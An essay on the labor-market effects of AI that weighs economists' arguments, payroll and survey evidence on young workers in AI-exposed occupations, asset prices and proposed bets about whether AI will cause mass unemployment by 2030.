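Acemoglu's essay *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right*, translated by the Chinese site Huxiu (2026), combines the two views. He expects AI to be able to replace less than 5% of work entirely over the next ten years, but warns that the present emphasis on automation could worsen unemployment and inequality. In October, the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti (2026) ran a headline saying he had predicted the destruction of the labor market. According to its summary, the warning applies if AI continues on its current course, so it doesn't necessarily mean he has changed his mind.

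David Autor, also at MIT, likewise thinks AI will help experts more often than it replaces them. He, Acemoglu and Simon Johnson explain why in a paper excerpted in Conversable Economist's *Can AI tools be pro-worker* (2026). A tool that works alone has to be almost flawless, but one that assists an expert, as a stethoscope assists a doctor, can be useful despite its errors. But they fear business habits favor replacement, and note that US tax law treats spending on machinery more generously than spending on training.

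Autor has also studied who gains when AI changes a job without eliminating it. Imas summarizes Autor's work with Neil Thompson, which compares bookkeeping clerks with warehouse workers. Accounting software took over the clerks' simpler tasks, so the remaining work was more specialized and better paid, but fewer people qualified for it. Inventory systems took over the harder part of warehouse work, so employment grew and wages fell. "New human work" can therefore mean fewer but better-paid jobs, or more jobs at lower pay. In October 2026 Autor told *Fortune* that young professionals should "beware of the illusion of competence" (Lichtenberg 2026, *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*).

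### If AI learns the new tasks too

Reinstatement lasts only as long as people do the new tasks better or more cheaply than AI. Amodei expects developers to train each model to close the gaps left by the last one, and progress on the Remote Labor Index suggests how quickly that can happen. The index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real paid freelance projects, in fields such as architecture and data analysis, at least as well as a human professional. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2.

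Freelance projects come with written instructions and end in a finished file, so they resemble Garicano's clean tasks. The score is weak evidence of whether AI could run a factory's engineering department. The best agent also falls short on most projects, and the client has to find out which ones. The speed of improvement is more worrying for Cowen's argument. Someone who began a two-year design course when the best agent scored 2.5% would have had almost a year left when the score reached 41.3%.

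Some of Cowen's examples of human work would last longer than others as AI improves. Organizing company records and drafting rules are computer work, and AI may soon do most of it. The government lawyers' jobs are safe only while governments insist on human drafters. Whether people keep doing grid repairs and laboratory tests depends on how fast robots improve, and Cowen thinks robots are very far from taking over laboratories. Elderly care is the safest, because for many customers a machine that did the same tasks would not fully replace a person. It is also the hardest case to test in advance, because few people have yet been able to choose between a human carer and a machine.

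### Comparative advantage and wages

People could still have work if AI became better than them at everything. Suppose that AI can draft 20 contracts or teach 2 lessons with an hour of computing time, while a person can draft 1 contract or teach 1 lesson in an hour. In the time a lesson takes, AI could draft 10 contracts and the person only 1, so the person has a comparative advantage in teaching despite being worse at it. If the person spends an hour teaching instead of drafting, and AI teaches one lesson fewer and uses the time to draft contracts, the number of lessons stays the same and there are 9 more contracts.

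The tutor's wage can fall even if their comparative advantage stays the same. If a contract sells for $10, an hour of computing can earn $200, so a lesson from AI costs $100 and a human tutor can charge up to that. If computing becomes so plentiful that a contract sells for 50 cents, an hour of computing earns $10 and a lesson from AI costs $5. The tutor can then charge at most $5, which is below the US federal minimum wage of $7.25. Contracts would also be cheaper, but the tutor's rent might not fall.

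Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* argues that people will keep good jobs if something limits the amount of AI without limiting people, such as a shortage of computing power or restrictions on the energy and land that data centers may use. This offers little reassurance to someone who expects computing to become very cheap.

Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) models the extreme case of the argument, an economy with artificial general intelligence, where computers can do all economically valuable work. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which does not. As computing power grows, machines take over all the bottleneck work, but people may keep some of the supplementary work. Wages approach the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work. Further growth comes from adding computers,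 and labor's share of national income falls toward zero.

Labor's share of income can fall close to zero without wages doing so. If total pay stayed constant while output grew twentyfold, labor's share would fall from 60% to 3%. The model also doesn't predict mass unemployment, since there can be work for anyone who accepts the going wage. Cowen could therefore be right about unemployment even if nearly all the new income went to the owners of computers. That distribution of income would weaken Imas's argument, though, because most people could afford more human services only if they owned some of the computers or received a share of the proceeds.

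### Moving from old jobs to new ones

Long before that point, displaced workers may be unable or unwilling to take the jobs that appear. On EconTalk, Cowen gave the example of a consulting partner who earns $1.4 million a year and may have to move to Houston to work for an energy company for $300,000. Cowen worries mainly about how such an influential group would vote. A junior analyst has less to lose, but if the openings are for electricians or carers, the analyst may lack the training, live in the wrong city, or hold out for months for another office job. Any of these lowers the job-finding rate and so raises unemployment, even if there is a vacancy for everyone.

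Garicano adds that money, as well as workers, has to move to other sectors. If AI made most lawyers unnecessary, their former clients would eventually spend the savings on something else, but companies in other sectors would need time to expand. He told Mounk that GDP could fall in the meantime.

In the Marginal Revolution post *AI, Unemployment and Work* (2026), Cowen's co-blogger Alex Tabarrok suggests that a fall in total working hours need not reduce the number of people employed. He points out that total hours are the same whether 40% of people are unemployed or everyone works a three-day week. Americans have already cut their hours substantially, from nearly 3,000 a year per worker in 1870 to about 1,800 today, without a matching rise in unemployment.

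The two outcomes are equivalent only if people can share the remaining work. If that work needs an experienced surgeon or engineer, a laid-off clerk cannot take over two days of it a week. People also have to share the income. At the same hourly wage, a three-day week pays 40% less, so hourly pay would have to rise by 67% to make up the difference. Tabarrok knows this is a question of distribution, and proposes an "AI dividend" and more public holidays.

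Employers have so far shown little interest in giving workers back the time AI saves. In *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong, top economist says* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the chief technology officer of the data company Dun & Bradstreet says that AI cut eight hours of work to two, and that he can now get 20 hours of work instead. Working hours also fell slowly in the past, by about 0.3% a year. They would have to fall about thirty times as fast to shorten the working week by 40% within Amodei's five years.

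## What employment data, asset prices and bets show so far

US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026 (Rainey, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, 2026), slightly lower than the 4.2% recorded in May 2025, when Amodei made his forecast (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *The Employment Situation*, 2025). It would have to rise by an average of about 1.7 percentage points a year to reach even 10% by May 2030, when Amodei's window ends. The rise need not be steady, because the effects could come suddenly once AI can do the last tasks in a job.

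Unemployment fell in November because the labor force shrank by about 178,000, even though employers cut 6,000 jobs. Analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. Rainey puts the decline in the labor force over the past year at 1 million. Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026) gives a participation rate of 61.8%.

The unemployment rate could therefore be missing some job losses because people have given up looking for work, but not enough to amount to mass unemployment. With roughly 160 million jobs, a 4% unemployment rate means about 6.7 million unemployed. Adding the whole missing million would raise the rate to about 4.6%. Low immigration probably also explains part of the decline. The economist Dean Baker told Xinhua that net immigration is close to zero and that, by most estimates, job growth averaging 47,000 a month is now enough to keep unemployment from rising.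 Weak hiring also has causes other than AI, and CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) cites high interest rates and inflation.

### Exposed occupations and the companies that use AI

If AI were already pushing up unemployment, the increase should be largest in the occupations it affects most. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a July 2026 brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, ranks occupations by AI exposure, a measure of how much of their work AI could do. Since 2022 unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed fifth, slightly less than the 0.85-point rise in the least exposed fifth.

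This comparison can easily miss a hiring freeze. Government surveys classify unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never worked is not counted under any occupation, and one who once waited tables is counted as a waiter. Neither adds to unemployment among accountants or programmers, even if firms won't hire them because of AI.

Alex Tabarrok's Marginal Revolution post *AI and Employment* (2026) presents the results of a Census Bureau survey that asked companies how AI had affected their total employment over the previous six months. Between November 2025 and February 2026, 2.3% reported an increase, 2.0% a decrease, and 95.7% no change. Two years earlier, 2.8% had reported an increase and 2.6% a decrease. The share reporting a decrease did not grow, even though more companies had started using AI.

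In the Census Bureau's survey, the share of businesses that said they had used AI in the past two weeks to produce goods or services almost tripled, from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% by late 2025. The share then jumped to about 18%, mostly because the bureau began asking about AI use in any part of the business, so comparing 3.7% with 18% overstates the growth.

Tabarrok reports that 64% of companies that use AI changed nothing about their business to do so, and only 15% built new workflows. This is good evidence for Cowen's claim that few companies have redesigned their work around AI. But among the tenth of AI users where AI has taken over tasks from employees, the share reporting that it had taken over a large number of tasks rose from 2.4% to 7.1%. That 7.1% is still only about one in 700 of all companies.

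The answers about employment do not show how many jobs each company added or cut. If all the companies were the same size and each of the 2.0% had cut a tenth of its staff, the loss would be 0.2% of jobs in six months. Managers may also overlook jobs they never created. A company that would have hired five analysts without AI but hired none can truthfully report that its employment did not change.

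### Young workers in exposed jobs

Payroll records can show missing hires because they show how many people of each age work in each occupation. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used monthly records from ADP, the largest US payroll software provider. They sorted occupations by AI exposure and followed employment by age group from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 through September 2025. They compared workers within the same firm, so a company cutting all its staff equally would not affect the result. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations fell 16% relative to those in less exposed ones, while employment of experienced workers remained stable.

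Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) updated the study in August with data through June. They now prefer a simpler comparison that does not adjust for conditions at each firm. Since November 2022, young people's employment has fallen about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grown about 10% in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the rest (1 − 0.89/1.10). This shortfall was 15% in July 2025 on the same measure, so the 19% should be compared with that figure rather than the earlier 16%.

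The gap comes from reduced hiring. Since 2022, young workers' chance of leaving or losing a job has fallen at least as much in exposed jobs as in the least exposed ones. AI may therefore have lowered the job-finding rate for young people (*f* in the unemployment formula), but it has not visibly raised the separation rate (*s*). Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, in *Generative AI*, found the same combination in France, where permanent hires of young people fell more in exposed occupations while terminations also declined.

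A gap of 19% in this group barely affects national employment. Workers aged 22–25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and 57% of them were in the more exposed occupations in 2022. If employment among those exposed young workers had grown by 10% instead of falling by 11%, total employment would be higher by at most 0.10 × 0.57 × 0.21, or about 1.2%. Total employment in the sample grew by 6% over the period, which is why Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no evidence of widespread job displacement.

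### Did the decline start before ChatGPT?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe a pattern but do not claim to have proved that AI caused it. The main rival explanation is interest rates, which the Federal Reserve began raising in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. According to a Brookings analysis, Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet found that job postings in exposed occupations started to decline in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and Morgan Frank and colleagues found similar results. The language models of 2022 could not do much office work, so they are unlikely to have caused such an early decline. Remote work is another possible cause, because new employees learn less from colleagues they never meet, which makes beginners less attractive to hire.

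Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations by adjusting for each in turn. The table compares the change in young people's employment from November 2022 to June 2026 in the most exposed fifth of occupations with the change in the least exposed fifth. The ranges are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Adjusted for | Relative change | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9% | −25% to −11% |
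| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8% | −26% to −10% |
| Remote work | −15.2% | −24% to −6% |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1% | −19% to +1% |
| All three | −8.0% | −19% to +3% |

Interest rates and remote work explain little of the gap. Education explains about half, and the rest could be due to chance. But occupations with many graduates are also the ones where AI is most useful, so adjusting for education may remove either a difference that AI did not cause or part of AI's real effect. The gap also appears in jobs that do not require a degree, so education is less convincing as a complete explanation.

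Over the past year, the timing of the decline has become easier to reconcile with AI. SIEPR notes that when Brynjolfsson and colleagues add controls, the decline is notable only from 2024, when models were much better and more companies used them. The gap has also kept widening long after interest rates peaked. It is concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks, and does not appear where they mainly use it for assistance. However, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) acknowledge in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that the gap is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys, and that their within-firm estimates now depend more on how they set up the analysis. AI has probably contributed to the decline since 2024, but nobody has yet established by how much.

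So far the shortage of entry-level jobs has not produced a jump in graduate unemployment. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, examined June, July and August 2026, when a new class of graduates was looking for work. They found no spike in unemployment compared with earlier summers, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Including people who had stopped looking but still wanted a job added nearly two percentage points to the graduates' unemployment rate, but this broader rate had not risen significantly either.

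The two studies can both be right. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a shop is missing from a software company's payroll but is not unemployed. Cowen expects this kind of adjustment, though the graduate may not welcome it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that growth in less exposed occupations has offset most of the decline among young workers, leaving their total employment about 2% below its November 2022 level.

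Erik Brynjolfsson himself does not expect a general collapse in employment. Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely* (2026), which summarizes a *Washington Post* interview, quotes him as saying there is "still no sign of economy-wide job destruction", though he thinks AI will probably affect entry-level jobs. Lichtenberg reported that Anthropic's Peter McCrory had likewise written in July that he saw no significant effect from AI on the US labor market. These statements about the present do not contradict Amodei, who had said much the same in January.

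### Layoffs, new jobs and call centers

*The Economist* estimated in September 2026 that AI had created about 1 million jobs, while layoffs attributed to AI came to about 200,000. These figures favor Cowen, but the layoff count could be too low or too high. It leaves out positions that companies decided not to fill, and human resources executives told researchers that AI's effects are clearest in those decisions, according to SIEPR. Companies also have reasons to exaggerate AI's role. Brookings notes that blaming AI for layoffs makes a chief executive look better than admitting to having hired too many people after the pandemic.

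Rainey credits massive investment in AI with helping manufacturers add 13,000 jobs in November. Some of those jobs may not last, because they depend on companies building data centers at the present pace, whereas a task that AI has taken over is unlikely to return to people.

Call centers are a better place to look for lasting losses, since AI can already handle many of their conversations. Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, reported in October that global call center employment had fallen 5.3% since December 2023, when it peaked after more than a decade of growth. That is about 2% a year, which is slow even compared with Cowen's ten-year forecast for call centers. In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, half of the workers who left found other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay, which an unemployment rate doesn't measure.

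### What market prices imply

Employment data describe the past, but much of the dispute is about the next few years. Cowen therefore looks at asset prices, which depend on what investors expect. In his February 2025 post, he argued that prices did not reflect an expectation of rapid transformation. Anyone who saw such a change coming before other investors could make a great deal of money by trading on it, and their trades would move prices.

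Long-term interest rates are the most natural place to look. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, so borrowers must offer them more. A standard formula for the interest rate after inflation is

*r* = *ρ* + *γg*

where *g* is the expected growth of people's consumption, *ρ* measures their impatience, and *γ* measures how quickly extra money loses its value to them as they grow richer. With *ρ* at 1% and *γ* at 1, growth of 2% a year gives an interest rate of 3%. Cowen's 2.5% gives 3.5%, and the 10% in Amodei's scenario gives 11%. Investors who expected the last of these would be demanding returns far above anything normal for safe bonds.

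That is a good argument against a widely expected growth explosion, but a much weaker one against mass unemployment. In the formula, everybody shares in the growth. Office workers who expect to lose their jobs will save more, not less, which pushes interest rates down. "So-so" technologies can also eliminate jobs while producing little extra growth for investors to anticipate. And markets can react late. US stocks reached a record high on 19 February 2020, a few weeks before the pandemic closed much of the economy.

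In 2026 Cowen challenged writers who worry about AI risk to name the investments that fit their fears. The political commentator Matthew Yglesias replied that their forecasts imply buying AI stocks. This is a sensible answer for a forecast of job losses. If companies replace staff with AI, some of the money they spent on wages should go to the firms that sell AI, so employees who own shares in those firms have some insurance against being replaced. The answer works less well for people who fear that AI will kill everyone, because no investment would be useful to them if that happened.

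Owning AI stocks is still a poor test of who is right. The shares pay off only if profits exceed what investors already expect, and competition could force AI companies to pass most of the savings on to their customers. High share prices are also compatible with Cowen's forecast, and don't require 10% growth or 10% unemployment. US output is roughly $30 trillion a year, so two years of the extra half a percentage point of growth he forecasts would add about $300 billion to annual output. If AI companies kept all of that as annual profit and investors paid 20 times earnings, their shares would be worth $6 trillion more.

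### Betting on unemployment

Unlike a share price, a bet can depend directly on the outcome in dispute. Freddie deBoer, an essayist who is skeptical of dramatic claims about AI, offered Scott Alexander a bet on unemployment. Alexander writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario.

The odds and the threshold determine how much such an offer reveals. Suppose someone puts the chance of 10% unemployment by May 2030 at 30%. They should refuse an even bet of $100, because they would expect to lose $40, although a 30% chance of mass unemployment would be alarming. They should accept only if they stood to win more than $233 for each $100 they risked. Refusing even odds shows only that a person thinks the outcome is less likely than not. Without a probability from Amodei, no one can work out which odds he should take.

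The outcome of a bet also depends on which statistic it uses. Someone who correctly predicts that AI will destroy millions of jobs could lose a bet on the unemployment rate if the people affected retire early, return to college or take worse-paid work. A fairer bet would add the labor force participation rate for people aged 25 to 54, few of whom are students or retired, and perhaps employment in a few occupations exposed to AI. It would also have to run until 2030, because Cowen and Amodei both expected unemployment to be low at the start.
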